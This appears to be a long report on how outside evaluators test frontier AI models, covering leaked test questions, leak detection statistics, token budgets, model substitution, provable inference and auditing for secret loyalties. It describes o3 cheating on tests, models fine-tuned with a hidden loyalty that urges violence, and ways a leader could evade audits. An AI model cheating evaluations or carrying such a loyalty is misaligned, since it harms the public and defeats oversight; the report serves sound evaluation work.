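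Several of the researchers, including the lead authors, work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and they disclose this. The Arena's organisers have disputed parts of the analysis. The Arena differs from a private evaluation because its prompts come from the public and nobody promised to keep them secret. The study is therefore good evidence that test prompts are valuable to a developer, but it provides little evidence about how developers treat an evaluator's confidential questions.

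### Has a developer trained on an evaluator's private queries?

None of the studies discussed here documents a frontier developer training on private queries from an outside evaluator. Singh and colleagues think developers are probably using their Arena data, because a high ranking is valuable, but they identify no instance of it. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) warn that contracts and promises not to log queries might not prevent an accidental leak.

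In the nearest example, Google fine-tuned its Gemma models on conversations from Chatbot Arena to raise their ranking there, according to *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025). The Arena's organisers had released some of its conversations for anyone to use, so any developer could have done the same, and Google breached no confidence.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that evaluators' test questions have never ended up in training data. Outsiders can't see the query logs or the training data, and a developer that found such a mistake would have little reason to announce it. An evaluator can reasonably treat the risk as unproven and still take precautions, as long as they don't reduce the amount of testing too much.

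### Sorting questions by exposure

ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation behind the ARC-AGI test, has one of the most developed systems for keeping test questions out of training. The second version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, has 120 semi-private puzzles and 120 fully private ones in addition to its public puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The foundation sends the semi-private puzzles to commercial models through their APIs. It requires zero data retention from the companies, but acknowledges that some puzzles may still leak over time.

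Systems tested on the fully private set must run without an internet connection, which keeps the puzzles safer. But this also means that models such as Claude and GPT cannot take part, as ARC Prize says in its competition rules. The best-protected puzzles therefore can't be used on the models that people most want to compare.

Even the semi-private set is sometimes too sensitive to use. This happened in June 2026 because Anthropic required 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic said it would not train new Claude models on the data. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how ARC Prize still declined to run its verified tests, but offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the puzzles. Some other evaluators also withheld private questions. ARC Prize's refusal protected the puzzles,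 but for a time the public had no verified ARC score for one of the strongest models available.

ARC Prize also looks for signs of a leak by comparing scores on public and semi-private puzzles. Anyone can train on the public ones, so a model may do better on them. If its semi-private score begins to catch up, the semi-private puzzles may have leaked. The comparison becomes less informative as scores approach 100%, because little room is left for a gap. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 97.5% for that model on the first version of the test.

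The foundation's main long-term defence is to replace the whole test with a new version about once a year. It may have to replace it more often, because models are improving quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, Opus 5 led with 30.2% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% in September.

High scores on exposed puzzles don't necessarily mean that the puzzles leaked into training. Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best offline system reached 91.25% on the fully private part in December 2026, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The systems and puzzles were different, so the comparison doesn't rule out leakage for any particular model. It does show that a system can score about 90% on this kind of puzzle without having seen the questions.

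Releasing a new version of a test doesn't stop a developer from training on imitations of its questions, because the developer can study the public examples. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that it did. On Witness, another researcher's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. If a model's large lead on one test disappears on a similar one, that is a reason to suspect the model has learned the first test's format, though the two tests may also measure somewhat different skills.

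### When the developer owns the questions

A developer can obtain test questions by funding the test, as well as from query logs. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI produced with money from OpenAI. OpenAI owned the problems it had commissioned and had access to most of them, along with their solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was involved.

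Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on them. But readers had assumed that o3's score came from questions the company had never seen. Epoch AI responded to the criticism by keeping a holdout set of problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have, to check whether a model did equally well on them.

Withholding only the solutions is more useful for FrontierMath than it would be for the virology test, because FrontierMath problems are hard to solve, whereas a developer could get a virologist to answer a multiple-choice question in minutes. The protection weakens as models improve, because a developer's strongest internal model may be able to solve the problems. Anyone judging a score should therefore ask who paid for the questions, who owns them and who has seen the answers, as well as how the evaluator accessed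 the model.

### Counting only the first encounter

Some evaluators count a result only if the developer has never seen the questions before. Scale AI, which sells training data and runs private leaderboards, has used this rule. Its rankings can include a developer's first model but not later models tested on the same questions, because the developer might have kept the questions.

The rule's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the developer's honesty about its logs. But it makes more work for evaluators. An evaluator that wants to follow one company's models over four releases needs four sets of questions of equal difficulty and a good record of every earlier exposure, including trial runs by its own staff and tests of the developer's models through a cloud company. Even if only first encounters count, a developer can still enter ten models on the same day and publish only the best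 result. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend that a leaderboard publish every result and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time.

Keeping the questions private also doesn't help if the people who write them also write training data for developers. Bansal and Maini worry about companies that sell training data to developers and then rank their models. In a small simulation, they fine-tuned one copy of a Mistral model on answers by GPT-4o and another on answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then had GPT-4o and Claude compare the two. GPT-4o preferred the Claude-trained copy 49% of the time, and Claude preferred it 61% of the time, although neither copy had been trained on the test questions. The simulation used AI models in place of human experts, so the exact figures matter little, but people who write training examples and later mark a test could also favour their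 own style.

### Checking for a leak with fresh questions

An evaluator can also keep some questions in reserve and use them later to find out whether the others have leaked. Suppose that 100 of the 500 virology questions have entered a new model's training data. It answers those 100 correctly 90% of the time and the other 400 at its true rate of 40%. Its overall score is then

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%.

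The evaluator sees only the 50% score. If it asks 500 new questions of the same difficulty, the model should score about 40%, which is 10 percentage points lower.

Chance could also produce a gap, since any set of 500 questions happens to suit a model better or worse than another. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary for that reason. If p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of questions, it is

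√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

With 500 questions on each side, the standard error is about 3.1 percentage points, so the gap is about 3.2 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. With only 100 fresh questions, the standard error rises to 5.4 points and the same gap is about 1.9 standard errors.

| Share of old questions leaked | Fresh questions | Expected gap | Gap in standard errors |
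|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 10 points | 3.2 |
| 20% | 100 | 10 points | 1.9 |
| 5% | 500 | 2.5 points | 0.8 |

Researchers commonly treat a gap of about two standard errors as unlikely to be due to chance. By that standard, the evaluator would detect the 20% leak about nine times in ten with 500 fresh questions, but slightly less than half the time with 100. A 5% leak would usually go undetected with either number. Its expected gap would reach two standard errors only with about 3,100 questions in each set.

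The calculation counts one answer per question. Asking each question ten times, as in the original test, reduces the variation between runs but doesn't make up for having too few questions. If the model always gets a question right or always gets it wrong, the other nine answers add no information.

The evaluator can detect a leak much more reliably by dividing its questions at random before the first test. Suppose it sends 100 of its 500 questions and keeps 400 in reserve. If the 100 leak, the next model will score about 90% on them and 40% on the reserve. That gap is almost 13 standard errors, from the same 500 questions and the same leak, because the exposed questions are no longer mixed with clean ones. However, the first result is less precise, with a standard error of about 5 points instead of 2. Each reserve question also works only once, because asking it over the API exposes it too.

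### Other reasons for a gap

Even a gap of 3.2 standard errors rules out little besides chance. The most likely innocent explanation is that the fresh questions are harder. Their writers may have used up the obvious subjects, or thrown out drafts that current models answered easily. Xu and colleagues considered comparing old tests with recent examination questions, but decided that matching their difficulty would be too hard. When ARC Prize checks outside entries, it allows for this problem by accepting a difference between public and semi-private scores of up to 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The limits differ because the two sets are more closely matched in some versions than in others.

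Splitting the questions at random in advance deals with this, since neither half should be harder except by chance. If the evaluator has to write new questions later, it could try both sets on an open-weight model that finished training before the first test. It can run that model on its own machines, so the questions don't leak. If this model also scores 10 points lower on the new set, the likely cause is that the new questions are harder.

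Testing conditions may also have changed between the two runs. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores from the evaluation company Vals AI for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when a weaker Claude model answered whatever Fable's safety filters blocked, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. A filter that blocks slightly more of the fresh virology questions than of the old ones could easily produce a 10-point gap. The evaluator should run both sets in the same week, on the same version and with the same settings, and count refusals separately. Someone should also check the new answer key, because errors in it lower the fresh score.

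If the gap remains after all this, contamination is a good explanation, but it may not have come from the developer's query log. One of the virologists may have published a question, or a similar one may have appeared in a textbook. ARC Prize does not let models search the web during its tests, partly because a search could put the text of a private puzzle online.

Evaluators can also check for memorisation by rewording some of the old questions, which takes little effort. If the model does much worse when only the wording changes, it has probably memorised the originals. But a frontier model may recognise a reworded question, so a steady score is weaker evidence against memorisation than it would be for the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained.

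Similar scores on old and fresh questions are also hard to interpret. If a developer has trained the model on questions in the test's style, that will raise its scores on both sets, and comparing them won't reveal the problem. To detect it, the evaluator needs to test the same knowledge in a different form, such as by asking the model to find the mistake in a laboratory notebook.

Whatever the cause, the evaluator should publish both scores and stop using the old questions for new comparisons. It can then give the retired questions to developers as practice material, or publish the harmless ones so that other virologists can check the answers.

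## Securing enough time, enough queries and the right model

A comparison between old and fresh questions works only if the same model answers both sets under the same conditions. On an ordinary API the developer sets those conditions, because it runs the servers.

If the developer brings a launch forward by three days, the evaluator will probably lose three days of testing. An evaluator who loses a weekend to a server outage gets that time back only if the developer agrees. If the developer updates the model during a test, the evaluator ends up with results from two different models.

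### How long evaluators have had

METR's work with OpenAI gives some idea of how much test windows vary. METR had access to GPT-4.5 for a week before its release in February 2025, and OpenAI supplied an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) instead of the final model. Two months later, METR tested o3 and o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR's statement that it did the work "in a relatively short time" and used only simple scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). METR expected more effort to produce higher scores, so its figures are better read as a minimum.

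The Financial Times reported in the same period that some testers had less than a week for safety checks on a major OpenAI release. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* reports that OpenAI denied compromising on safety. Even with little time to test o3, METR found that it often cheated on tests to raise its score.

METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. Sato, who answered readers' questions about METR's report, mentions an interim report that went to OpenAI on 1 August, about three weeks after access began and six days before the launch.

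It is harder to tell how much time METR has had since. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, both in partnership with the developer. The entries omit the length of access, so anyone relying on one of these tests should check the full report for the test window.

Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators across the industry get anywhere from no access before release to more than 20 business days. They say longer windows let evaluators design methods for the particular model, fix faults and repeat tests. But longer windows also take up the time of the developer's staff, who oversee the work, and may delay a release.

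### A token budget

An evaluator can work out before signing anything whether a rate limit is high enough. Suppose it has 180 tasks in which a model works as an agent, for example by repairing a program. That is close to the size of the suite METR used for o3, which had almost 200 tasks according to *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, an online discussion of the results. The evaluator wants eight attempts at each task, and each attempt uses two million tokens:

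180 × 8 × 2,000,000 = 2.88 billion tokens.

This takes 4 days of continuous running at 500,000 tokens a minute, or 20 days at 100,000. If the test window is 14 days and the developer allows the lower rate, the evaluator can make only 5.6 attempts per task on average.

Even that assumes that the evaluator runs attempts from the first minute to the last and wastes none of them. More realistically, it might spend the first two days adapting its scaffold to the model and the last two reading transcripts. If technical errors also ruin a fifth of the attempts, only 3.2 usable attempts per task remain.

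How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If T is the number of tasks and k the number of attempts at each, the standard error of the overall score is

√[(B + W/k)/T].

B measures how much the model's true success rate differs from task to task, and W measures how much luck affects a single attempt. For a model that succeeds half the time overall, B and W add up to 0.25. The table uses assumed values of 0.15 for B and 0.10 for W, which means the model nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others.

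| | Full plan | 14 days of continuous running | 10 days of running, a fifth wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 8 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Total attempts | 1,440 | 1,008 | 576 |
| Standard error of the overall score | 3.0 points | 3.1 points | 3.2 points |
| Standard error of the difference between two models on these tasks | 1.2 points | 1.4 points | 1.9 points |
| Chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts | 76% | 64% | 44% |

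Cutting attempts barely reduces the precision of the overall score, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which more attempts at the same tasks don't reduce. An evaluator short of tokens should therefore cut attempts before tasks. If it kept all eight attempts and dropped 54 tasks to fit the 14 days, the standard error would rise to 3.6 points. METR also tested o3 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but used only five of them. With the same values of B and W, the standard error for five tasks would be about 18 points.

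A comparison between two models loses more precision. Both models attempt the same tasks, so task difficulty largely cancels out, and most of the remaining error comes from luck within each task. Cutting the attempts per task from 8 to 3.2 raises that error by more than half.

The loss is greatest for rare behaviour, such as an agent occasionally deleting the logs of its actions. METR could catch o3 cheating in a short test because o3 cheated often. If an evaluator sees no case of a behaviour in n independent attempts, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. That limit is 1 in 480 with 1,440 attempts and 1 in 192 with 576. Rare behaviour may also be confined to a few situations. If an agent deletes its logs in only one of the 180 tasks, and only one time in five there, eight attempts at that task give an 83% chance of catching it and 3.2 attempts give about 51%.

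A low rate limit can also make a model look less capable than it is, because models may do better with more tokens, as they did in the UK AISI hacking test described earlier. If the evaluator in this example raised its allowance tenfold, to 20 million tokens per attempt, the lower rate limit would allow barely one attempt for every two tasks in 14 days.

The same calculation, run in reverse, shows that the evaluator needs 250,000 tokens a minute to complete all eight attempts in ten days of running, with a fifth of the attempts wasted. The evaluator should ask whether that rate is guaranteed or only a maximum, whether separate daily caps apply, and how the developer counts repeated text. An agent usually sends the whole history of its work back to the model at every step, so most of the two million tokens may be text that the server has already processed. The same stated limit allows much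 more work if the developer doesn't count that text.

### Telling obstruction from ordinary trouble

A developer could deliberately weaken a test with a low rate limit, a late start and a few days of errors, but these problems also arise unintentionally. In the weeks before a launch, engineers are busy and computing power is scarce. METR's staff, for example, were used to odd rate-limit errors. Charnock and colleagues add that developers may lack staff experienced in setting up secure access for outsiders.

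An evaluator has to infer a developer's motives from who is affected and when. An outage that also hits paying customers is very unlikely to be aimed at a test. Errors are more suspicious if they affect only one evaluator's account, begin the day after that evaluator reports a bad result, and continue after the same engineers have fixed similar faults elsewhere. Even this pattern isn't proof, because an evaluator's account often has unusual settings that can cause faults other accounts don't have.

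The developer's response to a fault is probably more informative than the fault itself. A developer acting in good faith has little reason to refuse to extend the test window by the hours lost, unless the release date is fixed. If both sides agree on automatic extensions in advance, evaluators can recover the time without accusing the developer of obstruction.

The size of the loss matters more to readers of the results than whether the developer was hostile or merely disorganised. An evaluator should therefore publish the number of attempts it planned, the number it completed and the reasons for the difference. Before it sees the scores, it also has to decide how to treat failed attempts, because counting server errors as failures by the model would make a dangerous model look safer.

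Evaluators can easily miss updates during a test because they often produce no error message. Brundage and colleagues found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to assess the changes, and warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. To detect a change during the test, an evaluator can send the same short questions every day and stop the test if the pattern of answers shifts.

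### Which model answered

If an evaluator runs its tests from an account under its own name, the AI developer could give that account a different model from everyone else's. The developer would not need to detect the test, as Volkswagen's software did.

Bucknall and colleagues see an incentive for developers to substitute a different model, because a model that is more useful to customers may do worse in an evaluation. The best substitute for the developer would depend on the test. It would want a weaker model for a test of dangerous knowledge, a more cautious one for a test of safeguards and, for a public ranking, a stronger one than it could afford to offer its customers.

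Cost is a more ordinary motive. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, warn that a dishonest hosting company could charge for a large model and answer with a cheaper one. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists other ways to save money that customers would not see. A provider could round the model's weights to fewer digits, skip some of its layers, drop the earlier part of a long conversation, allow less reasoning or reuse an old answer to a similar question. Any of these could lower a score in a capability test, even if the developer introduced it for every customer without considering the evaluator.

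Many differences between the tested model and the released one involve no deception. METR knew that its copy of GPT-4.5 was an earlier checkpoint. In another case, a weaker Claude model could stand in for Fable 5 on blocked questions. Evaluators can also be unclear about what they tested. METR's report on GPT-5 left readers unsure which variant METR had tested, and Sato had to explain that it was gpt-5-thinking.

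Bucknall and colleagues propose giving each version an arbitrary serial number, which would prevent this kind of confusion. Two evaluators could confirm that they had tested the same version, and customers could see whether it was the one on sale. The number is useful only if it changes whenever the developer changes anything that affects the answers, including weights, hidden instructions, filters and reasoning limits. But the developer assigns the number, so a developer willing to swap models could give both the same one.

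An evaluator can also ask the developer for specific written statements. For GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". The answers increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR later based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on OpenAI's assertions about the model's expected capabilities and the pressures on it during training. Written answers don't verify anything, but an employee may hesitate to sign a false one, and a specific false statement is easier to expose later than a vague assurance.

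### Comparing the answers from two accounts

An evaluator with two accounts can check for itself whether the same model seems to be answering both. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the evaluator has to compare how often each answer appears on each account, rather than look for identical answers.

Suppose the evaluator asks both accounts to name a fish, in one word, 100 times each. The first account returns "salmon" 60 times and the second returns it 40 times. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the evaluator pools all 200 answers, divides them at random into two groups of 100 and measures the gap between the groups. It repeats this several thousand times. If almost none of the random divisions produces a gap as large as 20 points, the two accounts are probably not serving the same system. In practice the evaluator would use many questions and combine the results,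 since two different models may well give similar answers to a single question.

The method works well when one model answers everything on the first account and another answers everything on the second, but badly when the developer swaps only some of the answers. In the fish example, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points, so a 20-point gap is easy to see. If the substitute answered only a tenth of the requests, the expected gap would fall to 2 points, and the evaluator would need about 10,000 answers from each account to see it as clearly. Song considers substitution undetectable from the text alone when it is rare enough.

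Someone who holds the model's weights can use better tests, such as rerunning a request with the same random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices) and checking that the results agree. This suits open-weight models hosted by another company. As Song points out, a customer of a proprietary API never has the weights, the full hidden context and the seed.

A difference between two accounts can also have innocent causes, such as a hidden instruction that applies only to ordinary customers. A match is not conclusive either, because a developer that recognised the fish question as an identity check could send it to the right model and everything else to the substitute. Mixing such questions with the real test makes this harder. Before release there may be no second account to compare with, or only one that the developer has issued to another evaluator and could treat the same way.

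### Testing again after release

Once the model is on sale, the evaluator can repeat part of the test from an ordinary account. If that account doesn't reveal who is using it, the developer can't easily single it out. A later section covers this kind of unannounced testing.

The repeat test can be fairly small. For the agent tasks, the evaluator might choose 60 of the 180 at random and make four attempts at each. That takes 480 million tokens, or just over three days at 100,000 tokens a minute. If the evaluator averaged 5.6 attempts at each of the same tasks before release, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 2.7 points. The evaluator would notice if the released model scored 10 points higher than the one it tested, but could easily miss a gain of 3 points.

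Charnock and colleagues warn that if evaluators rely on the public version, its safeguards can hide what the model can do, and ordinary rate limits may be too low for statistically significant results. If the first test used a version without safeguards, the evaluator should also run part of it before release on the version customers will get, as a baseline for comparison. Charnock and colleagues also recommend continued access to the tested version after the developer has replaced it, so that others can repeat the work. Without that access, nobody can tell whether a later difference comes from an update or from a swap.

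A repeat test also comes too late to influence the release. It can still deter a developer from swapping models, because the comparison remains possible for as long as the released version is on sale. The repeated questions go through the developer's servers a second time, so the evaluator should not use its reserve set for this.

### Proving which model answered

Cryptography could replace these statistical checks with a proof for each answer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) describes a way for a developer to prove how a model with certain weights performed on a test. Users could later challenge the developer to prove that the public service was using the same weights. The paper demonstrates this only on small models.

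Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve that works on a much larger one. It uses a zkSNARK, a compact type of zero-knowledge proof, in the following way:

1. The developer computes a commitment to the weights and publishes it. The commitment acts as a fingerprint, which fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. The model answers a request.
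3. The developer's computers produce a proof that the committed weights, given that request, generate that answer.
4. The evaluator checks the proof against the commitment on an ordinary computer.

If the developer used weights other than those it committed to, it could not produce a valid proof. To learn whether the tested model is the one on sale, the evaluator would also need proofs from the public service, and would check that both sets match the same commitment.

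Anthropic's team tried FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to compute and then covers roughly 16 million requests. One Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, then proves about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that Maverick had been proved only once before, at a rate of 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve would take about nine seconds for the same number of tokens.

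Producing the proofs still takes 70 to 95 times the computing time of running the model normally. This is manageable for the virology test, with 5,000 requests of about 1,024 tokens each, because one H100 would need about 13 hours and the proofs would take up 94 gigabytes. At the same speed, the 2.88 billion tokens of the agent test would take one H100 about 300 days, and the figures may not apply to agents, whose requests can be far longer.

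The evaluator could save most of this by asking for proofs of only a random sample of the answers, chosen after all of them have arrived. If a substitute model had produced a tenth of the 5,000 virology answers, a sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them. One chip could produce those 50 proofs in about eight minutes if the developer had kept what it needed to reconstruct each answer.

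But an honest developer might also fail to produce a proof. Song objects that FlashProve proves the work of a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, whereas commercial servers use floating-point numbers and round them slightly differently. Over a long answer, the two versions may choose different words, and the developer then can't prove the answer it gave. *Sable* (2026), a paper on a competing system, points out that the tested version of Maverick had also been compressed by another party, which cut the weights to four bits each.

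Song's own system, also a competitor, checks samples of the calculations that the server actually ran and allows for small rounding differences. It also covers hidden instructions and the amount of reasoning. But with the default settings, a developer could skip just under half of the computation, or substitute just under half of the words in an answer, without failing the check. Lowering that threshold to a tenth makes the proofs require about 6.6 times the resources. Attestation by a secure enclave requires far fewer resources than either kind of proof, but the evaluator has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

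Evaluators can't yet request FlashProve, Anthropic's system for confirming the identity of AI models, as a standard service. Anthropic calls it "intermediate progress", and according to a Ukrainian report (Sizov, 2026), there are no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other lab. Anthropic also doesn't promise that the paper, the computer-checked version of the protocol and the code all match, so an expert would have to compare them by hand.

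Even a perfect proof would not hide the virology questions from the developer or stop the model from recognising a test.

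## Testing when the company's own leaders may be the risk

Proving that the tested model is the one on sale gives little assurance if someone trained that model to secretly serve them. Most external testing arrangements assume that the developer as a whole wants to know the truth about its model, even if it hopes for a good result. That assumption fails if a few senior people have something to hide and can find out what the evaluator is looking for.

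*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the most serious version of this problem, in which the head of an AI company or a government could use AI to seize power without many people's cooperation. One route is a secret loyalty, where a model works for one person or group while appearing to behave normally. The paper recommends auditing models for secret loyalties, and having researchers plant loyalties in test models to find out which audits work.

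Ordinary security measures do little to stop an executive. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Junior engineers are also a risk because they handle training data and weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne thought models were not yet capable enough to scheme for someone across many situations. Simpler backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase, were already feasible.

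Few audits could catch a leader determined to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At the next, which costs about $1 million or more, auditors still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. Only the highest level is meant to withstand a well-funded attempt to cheat. It would cost several million dollars a year, and Brundage and colleagues thought it might be ready in late 2027 if investment began soon.

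### Why the useful questions are revealing

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a family of open-weight models, on about 60,000 invented conversations to make them secretly loyal to one politician. The models learned to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, when this would help that politician. They did so in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions, but in at most 1% of those where a different politician stood to gain.

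The researchers then questioned the models in five ways, collecting 30 answers for each. Questions that did not name the right politician revealed nothing, even when they described the circumstances that triggered the behaviour. Naming the politician helped, but the highest success rate was only 17%, from asking the middle-sized model directly about its loyalties.

Searching the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 samples from a dataset in which one conversation in eight was harmful, and five of the seven it rated most suspicious were harmful. But someone who expects such a search can disguise the data. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack that an AI judge failed to detect even though it had a full description of how the attack worked.

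These were small models with a narrow loyalty, so the detection rates may not apply to frontier models. The results still suggest that the questions most likely to expose a loyalty are those that name the person who benefits. If an evaluator asks them through an ordinary API, anyone who searches the query log for that name will learn whom the evaluator suspects.

### How the warning reaches the top

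Suppose an evaluator suspects that, during one week in May, a developer's chief executive had a model trained to favour her. Questions alone are unlikely to settle this. Apollo Research has proposed "training-run assessments", which cover checkpoints from different stages of training, the training data, the reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. The company would learn something about the evaluator's investigation from almost any request for this material.

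| What the company learns | What a forewarned leader could do | How the evaluator might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that name her | Have staff train the model to refuse them, or filter them for that account | Answers change partway through the test, or differ from those an unconnected account gets |
| A request for checkpoints from one week in May | Supply a clean copy, or claim that staff deleted the originals | The file doesn't match a record from the time, or doesn't fit between the checkpoints before and after it |
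| A request for particular documents | Edit them, or withhold them as legally privileged | Other copies, file histories or replies to missing emails survive |
| Names of staff to interview | Coach them, send them on leave or insist that a lawyer attends | Several people use the same phrases, or key people suddenly become unavailable |
| Booked dates | Install a clean model for the visit and restore the other one afterwards | Deployment records show changes just before and after the visit |
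| The liaison's reports | Work out what the evaluator suspects and narrow its access | Access shrinks soon after the evaluator mentions a line of inquiry |

All these signs can have innocent explanations. Companies routinely prepare staff for interviews, and their lawyers routinely withhold privileged documents. The evaluator should therefore keep a dated record of what it told each person and what changed afterwards. One coincidence is weak evidence, but an innocent explanation is harder to find if three lines of inquiry are each newly restricted a day after the evaluator mentions them.

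*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) suggests that developers appoint a liaison to keep the work manageable, which is sensible for most evaluations. But a liaison may see the topics, names and dates together, and could in good faith report them all to an executive every week. The evaluator can limit this by using the liaison only for practical matters such as desks and accounts, and approaching staff directly about everything else, although this takes more of everyone's time.

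The best protection for checkpoints is a record that the chief executive can't alter. A hash is a short string, computed from a file, that changes if the file does. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly checking the hash of the model in use against a reference, and requiring several people to authorise each deployment. If the developer also lodged each checkpoint's hash with an outside body, nobody could later substitute a clean copy unnoticed. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so the developer would risk little by sharing it. However, a matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the developer recorded the hash, so this check wouldn't detect a model that somebody had corrupted before then.

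### Hiding 40 questions among 4,000

Suppose the evaluator mixes 40 questions about the chief executive with 3,960 on other subjects. A reviewer who reads 50 logged questions at random has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the 40. But someone who searches the log for her name will find all 40 in seconds.

It would be better to ask the same 40 questions about 100 people, including other executives, investors, politicians and the heads of rival companies. That also makes 4,000 questions, but now a search for any of these names finds 40. Anyone reading the log can still tell that someone is testing for secret loyalties, but not whom the evaluator suspects.

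The other 99 names also provide a comparison, which the evaluator needs anyway because models without a planted loyalty sometimes give answers that look loyal. In one of Lamerton and Roger's tests, the model gave loyal-looking answers 18% of the time for the politician it served, and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. If the rates here were 18% for the chief executive and 6% for everyone else, the evaluator would get about seven suspicious answers out of 40 for her, and two or three for most of the others.

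About one of the 99 would also reach seven by chance. The evaluator could therefore ask new questions about the ten highest-scoring people, which would still hide the chief executive among nine others. A real test would probably find a smaller difference, because Lamerton and Roger's questions in this test also described the circumstances that triggered the behaviour.

At 1,000 tokens for each question and answer, the whole set uses 4 million tokens, compared with 2.88 billion in the earlier agent test. Marking 4,000 answers takes more effort. The test also grows quickly if the evaluator doesn't know what triggers the behaviour. Trying 20 circumstances for each of the 100 people, with 20 conversations per combination, would take 40,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical even for a moderately long list of possibilities.

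Hiding a request for documents makes more work for the developer, because its lawyers may have to check every page for personal or privileged information. If an evaluator asks for a year of minutes to hide an interest in three meetings, the review could take weeks. The evaluator could reduce that work by requesting only those three sets of minutes and 27 others chosen at random.

### Standing access

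An evaluator with standing access to checkpoints and documents doesn't have to request them one by one, so no single request stands out. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, in which the developer grants access to relevant information by default and gives a reason whenever it refuses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised outside reviewers ongoing access of this kind.

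The developer's systems will probably still record which files the evaluators open, so to hide which ones matter to them, the evaluators would have to open many others as well, ideally on a random schedule that they set before they suspected anyone. Standing access also takes staff time on both sides, and evaluators who work beside the same people for years may become reluctant to suspect them. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues based elsewhere periodically review the findings.

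### Unannounced inspection in other fields

Where standing access isn't possible, an evaluator can withhold the date of its review. Charnock and colleagues describe random spot checks, in which the developer knows that a review will happen within an agreed period but not when. They warn that a predictable schedule could give a developer time to curate documents and influence how its staff behave. They list nuclear safeguards and food and drug manufacturing among the fields that already use unannounced inspections, but they don't measure how much more these inspections find than announced ones.

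Drug inspections provide some evidence about the effect of advance notice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) almost always inspects American factories without notice, but it has generally warned foreign ones up to 12 weeks ahead, as the US Government Accountability Office told Congress in 2019. In 2014 the FDA began a trial of unannounced and short-notice inspections in India. The journalist Katherine Eban reports in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the share of inspections ending in the agency's most serious finding rose by almost 60%. Some of that rise may have come from inspecting different factories or inspecting more thoroughly, rather than from the lack of warning.

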